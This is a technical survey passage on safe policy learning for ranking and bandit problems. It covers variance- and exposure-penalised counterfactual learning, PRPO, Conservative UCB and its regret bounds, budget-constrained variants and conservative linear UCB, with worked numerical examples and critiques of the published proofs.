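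The policy that always shows B needed about 3,100 rounds to pass SEA's test. Maximising the penalised objective changes the policy sooner because it requires less evidence. After 1,000 rounds, the policy that shows B to 38% of users has a penalised estimate of 0.495, which is higher than the baseline's penalised estimate of 0.477 but lower than the baseline's true value of 0.52. Maximising a lower bound therefore guarantees only that the new policy is at least as good as the baseline's lower bound. A smaller change doesn't make an improvement easier to prove. In this example, showing B to 38% of users instead of 100% shrinks the expected gain and the noise in the same proportion, so a direct test of the difference needs about 2,200 rounds in both cases.

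Because training searches many policies on the same data, Swaminathan and Joachims prove a bound that holds for every policy in a class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

When the baseline policy has logged n rewards between 0 and 1, a new policy's value V(π) can be bounded from below using those data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π in the class satisfies V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − √( 18 S²(π) Q / n ) − 15 M Q / (n − 1), with Q = ln(10 N / δ). Here V̂(π) is the average of the logged rewards after importance weighting, with weights clipped at M, S²(π) is the sample variance of those weighted rewards, and N is a covering number that measures the size of the policy class. The variance tends to grow as π moves away from the baseline, so choosing the policy with the highest lower bound favors policies close to the baseline.

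M is the clipping limit, and N is roughly the number of policies needed to approximate the whole class on the data. The lower bound is much weaker than it would be for a policy fixed in advance. Even if N is only 1,000, the bound for "always B" after 10,000 rounds is 0.14 instead of 0.62.

The practical objective drops Q and the last term and keeps only λ. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) notes that the practitioner sets λ. Swaminathan and Joachims tried values down to a millionth of a calibrated starting value and kept the one that did best on held-out rows. This is a reasonable way to tune a learner, but the theorem no longer applies to the result.

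They tested the penalty on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. A logging policy trained on 5% of the data assigned the labels, and the learner received only the number of wrong labels. On a text dataset with 22 possible labels, the logging policy made 3.45 errors per document. Training without the penalty reduced this to 2.81, and training with it reduced it to 2.20. On another dataset, adding the penalty reduced errors only slightly, from 0.921 to 0.918. When they made the logging policy almost deterministic, the learner just reproduced that policy's most likely choices.

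### Measuring exposure instead of whole rankings

This penalty works badly for search results, where the huge number of possible rankings makes the importance weights enormous. The estimate also treats any two different lists as unrelated actions, even if they differ only in the order of the last two documents. A learner can then be cautious only by showing the old list to most users and a completely different one to the rest.

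In *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) compare policies by how much attention each document receives. They assume that a user examines the document at rank k with a known probability, and clicks an examined document if it is relevant. A document's exposure e(d) is the probability that a user examines it, averaged over the rankings that the policy might show. To estimate a new policy's clicks, they weight each logged click by e(d)/e₀(d), where e₀ is the exposure under the logging policy. These weights are far smaller than weights based on the probabilities of whole rankings.

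Dividing each exposure by the total exposure of a results page, Z, gives shares e′(d) that add up to 1. The divergence between the two policies is

D = E[ Σ_d e′₀(d) × ( e′(d) / e′₀(d) )² ],

averaged over queries. It equals 1 when the two policies distribute exposure identically, and grows as they differ. Suppose users examine rank k with probability 1/k² and see five documents. Starting from a fixed ranking, swapping the last two documents gives D = 1.01, swapping the first two gives 2.9, and swapping the first and the last gives 17. The learner can therefore make small changes at the bottom of the page at little cost, and needs much more evidence to replace the top result.

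The training objective is to maximise

V̂(π) − √( (Z/n) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × D ).

In their derivation, Gupta and colleagues first show that the variance of the estimate is at most ZD/n. They then apply Cantelli's inequality, by which an estimate exceeds its mean by √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations or more with probability at most δ. A smaller δ makes the penalty larger and keeps the learner closer to the logging policy. The multiplier is 4.4 at δ = 0.05 and 316 at δ = 0.00001. For any fixed δ the penalty shrinks like 1/√n, so with enough data the learner ends up with the same policy it would have learned without the penalty.

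### Fewer interactions to match the production system

To test the method, Gupta and colleagues used three public search datasets in which people had graded documents for relevance from 0 to 4. They trained a production ranker on 3% of the grades, let it show five documents per query, and simulated clicks. The clicks were very noisy because a simulated user who examined a document clicked with probability 0.2 if it was irrelevant and 0.3 if it had the top grade. The learners got between 100 and a billion logged interactions. The scores below, averaged over ten runs, measure ranking quality against the human grades, with 1 as the maximum.

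| | Yahoo! | MSLR | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production ranker | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
| Propensity weighting only, 400 interactions | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| With exposure penalty, 400 interactions | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 |
| Propensity weighting only, a billion interactions | 0.730 | 0.481 | 0.706 |
| With exposure penalty, a billion interactions | 0.730 | 0.480 | 0.706 |
| Interactions to match production, weighting only | 1,100 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
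| Interactions to match production, with penalty | 125 | 350 | 400 |

The reported saving of 89% to 97% comes from the last two rows. The penalty did not visibly reduce long-run performance. A penalty on whole rankings, by contrast, made performance worse. After 400 interactions on Istella, the whole-ranking estimate scored 0.449 with the penalty and 0.578 without it. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating the ranking probabilities from the log.

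After 400 interactions, the penalised learner matches the production ranker's score because it has learned to imitate it, but a company that keeps its production ranker has that score from the start. The experiment shows how soon training stops doing harm, which is useful for a company that retrains automatically, but it doesn't show that 400 interactions are enough to improve on the production ranker. With fewer interactions, the learner still does some harm because it had to estimate the production ranker's behaviour from the log. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this early dip might disappear if the learner knew the production policy exactly, as many companies do.

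The penalty works in this simulation by pulling the learner towards the production ranker. The formal guarantee does not explain the result, because the penalty helps even when there is far too little data for the lower bound to certify anything. Any page of five documents earns between 0.29 and 0.44 clicks on average. With 400 interactions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.26 clicks even for an exact copy of the production ranker. If the estimate is accurate, the lower bound is therefore at most about 0.18, which is less than the worst possible page would earn.

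The proof has another gap, because Cantelli's inequality applies to one policy fixed in advance, while the learner chooses its policy using the same clicks. The theorem of Swaminathan and Joachims accounts for this choice through N, but the exposure bound contains no such term. Gupta's thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, corrects a different mistake in the published proof, which counted the variation in clicks within each query but not between queries. The correction subtracts another √((1 − δ)/(δn)) from the bound, or 0.22 clicks in the case above. This lowers the certified value but doesn't affect training, because the amount is the same for every policy.

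### Doubly robust estimates and limits on movement

The exposure method assumes that users click only on relevant documents they have examined. Real users also click on poor results in top positions because they trust the search engine. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, extend the penalty to a click model with this trust bias and to doubly robust estimates. Doubly robust training without a penalty did much worse than the production ranker until it had about 100,000 interactions. Adding the penalty let it catch up within about 500 interactions and did not reduce its performance in the long run.

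The main experiment set δ to 0.95, so the theorem guarantees only that the bound holds with probability at least 5%, which is too low to ensure safety. In other runs with δ as low as 0.01, the learner stayed closer to the production policy on two of the three datasets, but the differences were modest.

The same paper also introduces proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), whose safety doesn't rely on any assumed model of user behaviour. It adapts proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that removes the reward for moving a policy too far in one update. PRPO computes the ratio of a document's position weight in the new ranking to its weight in the old one. The training score stops rising once this ratio reaches an upper limit for a document that looks relevant, or falls to a lower limit for one that looks harmful. With a standard weighting of positions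 and an upper limit of 1.15, moving a document that used to be at rank 8 above rank 6 adds nothing more to the score.

These limits remove the learner's incentive to exceed them, but don't prevent it from doing so. Suppose a page has two documents, position weights of 1 and 0.63, and an upper limit of 1.15. Without the limit, the learner swaps the documents whenever the second looks more relevant. With it, a swap raises the score only if the second looks almost four times as relevant, because the score counts all of the first document's loss but only part of the second's gain. If misleading clicks give estimated relevances of 0.1 and 0.9 when the true ones are 0.9 and 0.1, the learner still makes the swap, and the page loses 31% of its true value. A ranker that can randomise would swap the documents for only about a quarter of users and lose 8%.

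Gupta and colleagues describe PRPO's safety as unconditional. They prove that for any permitted loss, some choice of limits keeps the change in performance within that loss. The proof sets both limits to 1, which makes the old ranking the best one. This holds whatever users do, but it only guarantees that a company can avoid losses by keeping its old ranking. The theorem gives no formula for the loss under wider limits.

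In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues reversed the click probabilities so that simulated users preferred irrelevant documents. The doubly robust method with the exposure penalty eventually collapsed, even at δ = 0.01, because the penalty fades as data accumulate and the additional clicks were misleading. PRPO with fixed limits lost at most about 12% on Yahoo!, 10% on MSLR and 20% on Istella. With both limits set to 1, it never fell below the production ranker after about 400 queries.

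Fixed limits also block improvements, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2023 experiments, learning eventually raised ranking quality by 8% to 11%, but a learner with both limits at 1 would gain none of that. For their main results with ordinary clicks, they let the limits widen to 100/n and n/100 after n queries. PRPO then reached the same final performance as unrestricted training. But after 400 queries these limits are already 0.25 and 4, while no move within the top five changes a document's weight by more than a factor of 1.7 in that simulation, so from then on the limits mainly affect documents that enter or leave the page. The tests with reversed clicks used only fixed limits, so the experiments do not show that one setting can provide both full final performance and protection against misleading clicks.

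As of October 2025, Gupta's thesis reports results for both methods only on simulated clicks and leaves live A/B tests to future work. Both methods also need a ranker that randomises, which some companies can't or won't deploy.

### Exploring only by deploying again

Counterfactual risk minimisation avoids actions with uncertain rewards, unlike upper-confidence-bound methods, which seek them out. If the production ranker never shows a document, giving that document any exposure makes the divergence D infinite, so the learner leaves it out however good it may be.

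As with SEA, new information comes only from deploying the trained policy. In the A/B example, a company that deploys the 38% policy after 1,000 rounds collects data on B almost four times as fast as before, whereas under SEA's test it would still be running the baseline. But the objective doesn't include the value of the information gained from a deployment, so a promising document with few clicks may stay near the bottom of the page for a long time.

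If the cycle repeats and each new policy becomes the reference for the next, the penalty keeps each policy near its predecessor but not necessarily near the original baseline. Small permitted losses can then build up. If each deployment lost 13% of clicks, five in a row would cut clicks by about half. Keeping the original baseline as the reference avoids this drift but holds back later improvements. Gupta and colleagues' experiments don't test either choice, because every learner trains on logs from a single, unchanging production ranker.

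## Exploring within a budget earned by the baseline

Unlike the penalised learner, conservative bandit algorithms can try actions that the baseline never takes. They offset possible losses with reward already earned by playing the baseline. Wu and colleagues introduced the approach for problems without contexts, where the baseline is a single action with a known expected reward μ₀. The learner also has K alternatives, whose expected rewards are unknown but lie between 0 and 1. For example, a website might have one established layout and four new ones.

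### How the budget grows and shrinks

For this baseline, the budget (the surplus over the cumulative constraint) after t rounds is

Zₜ = Σₛ₌₁ᵗ μ(aₛ) − (1 − α) μ₀ t.

Each baseline play adds αμ₀, and each play of an alternative with expected reward μᵢ changes the budget by μᵢ − (1 − α)μ₀. In the example that Wu and colleagues simulate, the baseline earns 0.5, one alternative earns 0.6 and the other three earn 0.4. With α = 0.1, the changes per round are:

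| Action | Expected reward | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Better layout | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| Worse layout | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| Layout that nobody ever clicks on | 0 | −0.45 |

The learner starts with only the information in the first row. As in the ten-round example, it has to play the baseline nine times before it can safely try anything new.

### BudgetFirst and Conservative UCB

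The simplest approach is to follow the baseline until the budget can cover the worst case, and only then explore. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and compare it with their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, which alternates between building up the budget and exploring.

| | BudgetFirst | Conservative UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | Calculates the most that an ordinary UCB algorithm could lose over all T rounds | Calculates nothing and doesn't need to know T |
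| Opening | Plays the baseline until the budget covers that loss | Has no fixed opening phase |
| Choice of candidate | Takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound | Does the same |
| Safety check | None after the opening | Calculates a lower bound on the budget as it would be after playing the candidate |
| Action played | Always the candidate | The candidate if that lower bound is at least 0, otherwise the baseline |

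BudgetFirst can take a long time to start exploring. If UCB loses at most √(KT), ignoring constants and logarithms, it loses at most 200 clicks with four alternatives and 10,000 rounds. Saving 200 clicks at 0.05 per round takes 4,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues use a bound that also contains a logarithm. At δ = 0.01, this raises the opening phase to about 10,450 rounds, so BudgetFirst would never explore within the 10,000 rounds.

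Conservative UCB's safety check needs a lower bound λᵢ on each alternative's expected reward. If the learner has played alternative i Nᵢ times, with an average reward of μ̂ᵢ, then

λᵢ = max{ 0, μ̂ᵢ − √(ψ(Nᵢ) / Nᵢ) }, where ψ(s) = 2 ln(Ks³/δ).

The factor s³ makes the bounds hold at all rounds simultaneously. For an untried alternative, λᵢ is 0. With N₀ for the number of baseline plays so far and J for the candidate, the lower bound on the budget in round t is

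N₀μ₀ + Σᵢ Nᵢλᵢ + λ_J − (1 − α)μ₀t.

The algorithm recalculates this sum every round with its latest lower bounds. If a layout does well, its lower bound rises, and all its earlier plays count for more.

When the check fails, the learner could play the action with the highest lower bound instead of the baseline. Once some alternative's lower bound exceeds μ₀, this refills the budget faster and causes less regret than playing the baseline. Wu and colleagues recommend this in practice, although they argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

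### Why exploration is slow at first

The lower bounds stay at 0 for a long time. Suppose there are four alternatives, δ = 0.01, and one layout has an observed click rate of 0.6. After 50 plays, the radius √(ψ(Nᵢ)/Nᵢ) is about 0.84, and it falls below 0.6 only after about 110 plays. Until then, the safety check uses a click rate of 0 for the layout, so every play reduces the calculated budget by 0.45, and the learner has to play the baseline nine times to make up for it.

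The algorithm therefore begins by exploring in one round out of ten. This phase is much like an A/B test on 10% of the traffic, the standard practice that the manager in Wu and colleagues' example found too slow. If every observed average equals the true one, the phase lasts about 2,800 rounds. By then the algorithm has tried the best layout about 110 times and each worse one about 57 times.

Exploration then speeds up gradually. Plays of the best layout count as a net loss until its lower bound reaches 0.45, after about 2,600 plays. The algorithm falls back on the baseline about 9,500 times, all within the first 12,700 rounds. When it stops doing so, the true budget is about 740 clicks, although the calculated lower bound on it has only just stopped falling to zero. Most of this caution was unnecessary, though that is clear only in hindsight. The four alternatives earn 0.45 on average, exactly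 what the constraint requires, so playing them equally often would have left the true budget unchanged on average.

Better confidence bounds shorten the wait. Wu and colleagues give a second formula for ψ that grows much more slowly with the number of plays, which reduces the 110 plays to about 33 and the 9,500 baseline plays to about 2,400. Their formulas allow for normally distributed noise of variance 1, far more noise than clicks have. For rewards between 0 and 1, the radius can be half as large, so even the first formula gives a positive lower bound after about 21 plays.

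A company can also let the learner start with a positive budget, called a reserve. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) adds a reserve to the constraint, which permits a fixed total loss on top of the fractional one. With a reserve of 45 clicks, the learner could complete the first 100 trials without playing the baseline. In that paper, data from before the learner started can improve its estimates but don't increase the budget.

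### The cost of safety

The constraint doesn't require the learner to learn anything. As Hu and colleagues note in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, a learner that keeps only a (1 − α) share of the baseline's reward may have regret that grows in proportion to T. Wu and colleagues therefore also prove a bound on regret. With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret is at most of order

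√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀), with L = ψ(T).

The first term is the usual bound for UCB, and the second is the extra regret from the safety constraint. The second grows only logarithmically with T, so it becomes small next to the first over a long run. BudgetFirst's original bound instead multiplies the whole UCB term by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example.

The proof counts how often the algorithm plays the baseline, assuming that all the confidence bounds are correct:

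1. The constraint holds because the algorithm plays an alternative only when the lower bound on the resulting budget is at least 0. Playing the baseline always increases the budget.
2. The algorithm can't play a poor alternative too often. Let Δᵢ be the gap between alternative i and the best action. When the algorithm chooses alternative i, its upper bound is at least the best action's reward, and this is possible only while Nᵢ is at most about 4L/Δᵢ².
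3. Consider the last round in which the algorithm fell back on the baseline. The check failed, so the calculated losses on the alternatives exceeded what the baseline had saved. Rearranging gives αμ₀N₀ ≤ 1 + Σᵢ [ Nᵢ((1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ) + √(LNᵢ) ]. In the brackets, the first term is the true loss on alternative i and the second is the allowance for uncertainty.
4. For a poor alternative, step 2 limits both terms. For a good one, the first term is negative and eventually outweighs the second, so the sum has a maximum. If Δ₀ is the baseline's own gap to the best action, each bracket is at most of order L/Δ₀.
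5. N₀ is therefore at most of order KL/(αμ₀Δ₀). Each baseline play costs Δ₀ in regret, so Δ₀ cancels and KL/(αμ₀) remains.

The first formula for ψ has a small flaw. Adding up Hoeffding's error probabilities over all actions and rounds gives 2.4δ, not the stated δ. Replacing K with 3K corrects this and widens the bounds by only a few per cent.

The theorem's bound is too loose to be informative for runs of ordinary length. Over 10,000 rounds of the example, the detailed version allows a loss of about 24,000 clicks, but even a learner that always chose a worse layout would lose only 2,000. The theorem is useful for showing how the loss due to the safety constraint depends on K, α and μ₀. In the bound, halving either the slack or the baseline's reward doubles this loss.

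### Why no algorithm can avoid this cost

Wu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm that satisfies the constraint has a regret of at least

K / ((16e + 8)αμ₀)

on some problem, provided that T is large enough. The denominator is about 51αμ₀. They also show that the regret can't be lower than √(KT)/7.2, as for bandits without a constraint, so the larger of the two numbers applies.

The argument compares problems where every alternative is worse than the baseline by Δ with problems where one alternative is better by Δ. To tell these apart, the learner needs at least 1/(4Δ²) trials of each of the K alternatives. In the first kind of problem, the learner loses a total of K/(4Δ) on those trials, relative to the baseline. The constraint permits a total loss of αμ₀T. If Δ is K/(4αμ₀T), the trials would use up all of it, so the learner can't reliably detect an improvement of this size. Missing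 the better alternative for T rounds then gives a regret of ΔT = K/(4αμ₀). The theorem has a smaller constant because its proof allows for partial success.

This lower bound shows that the added term in Conservative UCB's bound is unavoidable, up to constants and the factor L. It also explains why checking the constraint only in the last round helps so little, since the argument uses only the loss permitted at the end. Knowing μ₀ doesn't help either. An earlier lower bound by Lattimore applied to learners that didn't know it.

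In the example, though, the lower bound on clicks lost to the safety constraint is only 1.6, while the ordinary lower bound for 10,000 rounds is 28. The safety bound is the larger of the two only when α is below about 0.6%. The hundreds of clicks that Conservative UCB loses by playing the baseline come mostly from its logarithms and constants, which the theorem does not rule out improving.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, make the result more precise. They point out that the 2016 lower bound covers only baselines whose gap Δ₀ is at least nine times αμ₀. For general Δ₀, they prove that the cost of safety is of order

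KΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

and that algorithms can achieve this up to logarithms. Safety is cheap if the baseline is nearly optimal, because playing it then costs little. With αμ₀ = 0.05, reducing the baseline's gap from 0.1 to 0.005 cuts the cost to about a seventh.

Their analysis also shows that BudgetFirst could start exploring much sooner. The original calculation saves enough to cover UCB's whole regret, but regret measures the loss against the best action, and the constraint requires much less than the best action's reward. After t rounds of exploring, the budget has fallen by UCB's regret minus (αμ₀ + Δ₀)t. If the regret is √(Kt), again ignoring constants and logarithms, this fall is never more than K/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), which doesn't depend on T. In the example it is 6.7 clicks, and saving that much takes 133 rounds of the baseline instead of the original 4,000. But calculating it requires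 Δ₀, so a company would need to know how good the best alternative is. Algorithms that check the budget as they go, like Conservative UCB, achieve the same rate without knowing Δ₀.

### If the baseline's reward is unknown

Conservative UCB needs only small changes when μ₀ is unknown, because the learner can estimate the baseline's reward like any other. The budget includes μ₀ in both the baseline's earnings, N₀μ₀, and the constraint's requirement, (1 − α)μ₀t. Wu and colleagues combine these terms into (N₀ − (1 − α)t)μ₀ and replace μ₀ with its upper bound. Using a lower bound for the earnings and an upper bound for the requirement would also be safe, but needlessly conservative.

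This is cautious whenever N₀ is less than (1 − α)t, because the expression is then negative and a larger μ₀ makes it more negative. If N₀ is larger, the plays of the baseline are enough to satisfy the constraint, whatever μ₀ is. With α = 0.1, the learner can therefore explore in one round out of ten without any information about the baseline's reward. It needs an estimate only to explore more often. The constant in the main safety term of the regret bound rises from 6 to 7.

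The 2016 simulation, which averaged about 4,000 runs per data point, supports this. Over 10,000 rounds and a range of values for α, the version that had to learn μ₀ did only slightly worse than the version that knew it. With α fixed at 0.1 and longer runs, Conservative UCB came close to unconstrained UCB. BudgetFirst needed a large budget before it could explore. Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS, the algorithm mentioned earlier, did better by exploring freely at first, but it broke the constraint in early rounds. These results come from a single set of five expected rewards, so they confirm the theory's general pattern but don't show how the algorithms would rank on other problems.

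### Rewards that follow no fixed distribution

The results so far assume that each action's expected reward stays constant. Wu and colleagues also consider an adversarial setting, in which the alternatives' rewards can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, even one chosen to mislead the learner. The baseline still gives a reward of exactly μ₀ in every round.

Safety is easier in this setting because the constraint applies to the actual rewards, which the learner sees, and the learner knows what the baseline would have earned. It can therefore calculate the budget exactly. It explores only if the budget would stay at or above 0 even with a reward of 0 in the next round, and otherwise plays the baseline, so the constraint holds with certainty. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also constrains actual rewards, but in problems where rewards come from fixed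 distributions.

Suppose the learner uses a standard adversarial algorithm whose regret after t rounds is at most √(Kt), ignoring constants and logarithms. It may have to fall back on the baseline while αμ₀t is smaller than √(Kt), that is, until round K/(αμ₀)². The proof allows for a loss of up to 1 in each of those rounds, so its bound on the extra regret from safety is of order K/(αμ₀)². In the example this is 1,600, compared with 80 for K/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues didn't know whether adversarial problems are this much harder or whether a better algorithm or proof would lower the bound. Lattimore's adversarial algorithm has much lower regret but can break the constraint before the last round.

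Later work mostly replaced the fractional constraint with a limit on the total expected loss against the baseline. The algorithm of Müller and colleagues mixes a learner with a baseline that takes every action with probability at least p, and it also uses past gains to offset later risks. Let R be a bound on the learner's regret within one phase. In phase k, the algorithm follows the learner with probability 2ᵏ⁻¹/R, so the phase can lose at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ against the baseline. The phase ends only when the baseline's estimated gap to the best fixed action exceeds 2R. Since the learner is at most R behind that action, the mixture must then have gained at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ on the baseline. After three completed phases, the gains are at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and the fourth phase risks at most 8, so the total expected loss never exceeds 1.

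This left a gap between the algorithm's regret against the best action, of order √T/p, and the proven minimum for such algorithms, of order √(T/p). *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) closed the gap up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and p = 0.01, the order of the bound falls from 100,000 to 10,000. The algorithm also works when rewards arrive late, as when a customer buys something days after seeing an advertisement. Missing results can make the baseline look worse than it is, so the algorithm requires more evidence against the baseline when delays are long. In a simulation with 100 actions and 50,000 rounds, its loss against the baseline stayed bounded with and without delays. Conservative UCB came slightly closer to the best fixed action, but only because it was given that action as its baseline.

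*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026), by the same researchers, extends the approach to semi-bandits, in which the learner picks a set of items and observes the result for each one. The baseline must include every item with probability at least p, but it need not use every set. Suppose a page has room for two of three products, and the baseline shows products 1 and 2 half of the time and products 2 and 3 the other half. The learner can still use the baseline's data to estimate the value of showing products 1 and 3 together, provided that the value of a set is the sum of its products' results.

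Their algorithm, DUET, runs two tests after every round. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds its current allowance, DUET doubles the allowance and restarts with a smaller share for the learner. If the baseline is clearly behind the best fixed choice, DUET doubles the learner's share. DUET's expected loss against the baseline grows only logarithmically with T. For the three products, the bound on this loss after a million rounds is 100, and the loss in a single round can be as high as 2. By comparison, a slack of 10% would permit a loss of 100,000 if the baseline earned 1 per round. DUET's regret against the best fixed choice grows roughly like √T for adversarial rewards, but only like a power of log T if rewards come from a fixed distribution with a single best choice. DUET requires no advance information about which case applies or how long the run will be.

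These guarantees hold only in expectation, and they need a baseline that randomises, in line with Lattimore's trade-off. The October paper proves that if the baseline doesn't randomise, keeping the expected loss against it logarithmic can lead to regret of order T/log T, even if rewards come from fixed distributions. These results don't answer the question that Wu and colleagues left open, because it concerns a fixed baseline action and a fractional constraint.

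### If the learner cannot play the baseline

Conservative UCB relies on the baseline to refill its budget. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, consider a learner that knows the baseline's average reward μ₀ but can't play it. The learner has at most T trials to find the best of K alternatives, and its total loss against the baseline may never exceed a fixed amount B:

Σₛ₌₁ᵗ (μ₀ − rₛ) ≤ B after every trial t.

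The sum uses the rewards rₛ that the learner received, so the learner can check the limit without confidence bounds. With μ₀ = 0.5, each click adds 0.5 to what is left of B, and each trial without a click subtracts 0.5. An alternative with an average reward of 0.6 adds 0.1 per trial on average, which allows more trials of the others. The learner stops a round of testing before another trial could exceed the limit, so the limit holds with certainty. When what is left of B allows no more trials, the learner recommends the alternative that has done best so far.

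SHPRR builds on sequential halving, which repeatedly tests all remaining alternatives equally often and drops the worse half until one is left. Early trials use the most budget because the poor alternatives are still in the test. SHPRR therefore gives the early phases a larger part of B, in proportion to the number of remaining alternatives raised to a power between 0 and 1. With 16 alternatives and B = 100, a power of 0 gives each of the four phases 25, while a power of 1 gives them about 53, 27, 13 and 7. Any budget a phase doesn't use, including what good alternatives have added, goes to the next one.

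Nouli and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the wrong alternative falls exponentially as B and T increase together. The proof covers a version that discards data from earlier phases, but their experiments use one that keeps it. In one simulated setting, SHPRR with a power of 0.9 found the best alternative in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for an equal split of B. They also tested SHPRR on votes from the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, with thousands of captions as alternatives and a baseline set at the level of the top 1%. With a power of 0.5, it found the funniest caption in 53% of runs in one contest and 72% in another, ahead of all competing methods. A power of 0.9 did worse in both contests because it left too little of B to distinguish the last few captions.

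## Budget rules when rewards depend linearly on context

Conservative UCB estimates the reward of each alternative separately, so the reward it gives up to stay safe grows with the number of alternatives. A search engine has millions of possible rankings and constantly receives new queries, so it can't test every ranking on every query. Conservative linear UCB (CLUCB), by Kazerouni and colleagues, keeps the budget but estimates rewards with a linear model, so a click on one ranking also gives information about others.

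### The linear model

The model describes each action a in context x by d numbers, the feature vector φ(x, a). For a ranking, these might measure how well the top result matches the query, how new it is, and how often this user has visited the site. The expected reward is

μ(x, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩,

which means that each feature is multiplied by its weight in θ* and the results are added up. The weights are unknown but the same in every context. The learner therefore has only d numbers to estimate, however many rankings and queries there are, and the contexts may arrive in any order.

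The theory also assumes that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, that no feature vector is longer than 1 (after rescaling), and that the learner knows an upper bound S on the length of θ*. Large deviations in the reward noise must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. For clicks, σ = 0.5 is enough.

After N observed actions with features φᵢ and rewards rᵢ, the learner estimates the weights by regularised least squares:

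θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢ rᵢ, where V = I + Σᵢ φᵢ φᵢᵀ.

The matrix V measures how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space. Adding the identity matrix I shrinks the estimate slightly towards zero and ensures that an estimate exists even before any data arrive.

### A confidence ellipsoid for all rounds

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved how far θ̂ can be from the true weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, θ* lies after every round in the set of all θ with

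√( (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ) ≤ β, where β = σ √( d ln((1 + N)/δ) ) + S.

This set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. It is narrow in directions where the learner has a lot of data and wide in the others. For an action with features φ, it gives confidence bounds of

⟨θ̂, φ⟩ ± β √( φᵀ V⁻¹ φ ).

Suppose ranking A has the features (1, 0), ranking B has (0, 1), and ranking C lies halfway between them at (½, ½). The engine has shown A 900 times and B 100 times. With δ = 0.05 and S = √2, β is 3.64, and the margins are 0.12 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.19 for C. The margin on C's click rate is about half of B's, even though the engine has never shown C.

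A bandit learner chooses its actions based on earlier rewards, so its data aren't independent, and the proof has to handle this. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that several earlier papers made mistakes by overlooking it. Let ηᵢ be the noise in reward i, and let M be the sum of all ηᵢφᵢ. The learner picks φᵢ before it sees ηᵢ, so each new term averages zero given everything so far, and M is a martingale. The argument behind the betting game described earlier then limits M at all rounds simultaneously. The estimation error θ̂ − θ* equals V⁻¹(M − θ*), so M gives the first term of β and the pull towards zero gives S.

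### How CLUCB chooses an action

Kazerouni and colleagues assume at first that the learner knows bₜ, the baseline's expected reward in each context. Each round then has four steps:

1. CLUCB computes an upper confidence bound for every available action and takes the action with the highest bound as its candidate.
2. It adds up the feature vectors of all earlier candidates it played, and adds the new candidate's. Call this sum z. The lowest total reward that any θ in the ellipsoid gives to these actions is ⟨θ̂, z⟩ − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z).
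3. It adds the known rewards from the rounds in which it followed the baseline.
4. If the result is at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total reward, including the current round, it plays the candidate and updates the ellipsoid. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

Step 2 uses one worst-case θ for the total. Conservative UCB adds up a separate worst case for each action, although these are unlikely to all occur at once. In the example above, adding the margins of the 1,000 showings would give an allowance of 145 clicks, while the single worst case gives 115.

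CLUCB is still more cautious than necessary at the start. Before the learner has any data, the ellipsoid includes weights that would give the first candidate a reward of −S (−1.41 in the example), although no reward can be negative. With a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner must follow the baseline for 38 rounds before it can try the candidate. Replacing negative lower bounds with zero would reduce this to nine rounds.

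CLUCB also ignores the data from baseline rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues explain that this keeps the analysis simple, and that the baseline's rewards are known anyway. But each known reward is a linear equation in the weights θ*, so a company that knew its baseline's exact reward for d linearly independent feature vectors could solve for θ* and calculate the best action in every context without exploring. Assuming that the baseline's rewards are known is therefore most useful when the baseline's actions cover only a few directions of the feature space.

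With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ* at all rounds. In that case, every candidate that CLUCB plays satisfies the cumulative constraint, and following the baseline always increases the budget, so the constraint holds at all rounds simultaneously. In the preprint by Kazerouni and colleagues, the theorem covers all rounds together, but the explanation of why CLUCB is safe treats each round separately. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, asked which guarantee the algorithm satisfied. The reviewer calculated that with δ = 0.001 and 40,000 rounds, a separate guarantee for each round would leave the chance of at least one failure close to 1. The explanation in the published paper covers all rounds together, but it describes CLUCB as performing "no worse than the baseline policy", which is too strong because the constraint permits a loss of α.

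### Why the learner stops needing the baseline

Consider the last round in which CLUCB followed the baseline. Let N₀ be the number of earlier baseline rounds, and N the number of candidates it had played, plus the one it had just rejected. Let b_min be the baseline's lowest expected reward in any context, and Δ_min the smallest gap between the baseline's action and the best one. Because the check failed, Kazerouni and colleagues can show that

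αb_min N₀ ≤ 8d(S + σ) ln(2N/δ) √N − (Δ_min + αb_min) N.

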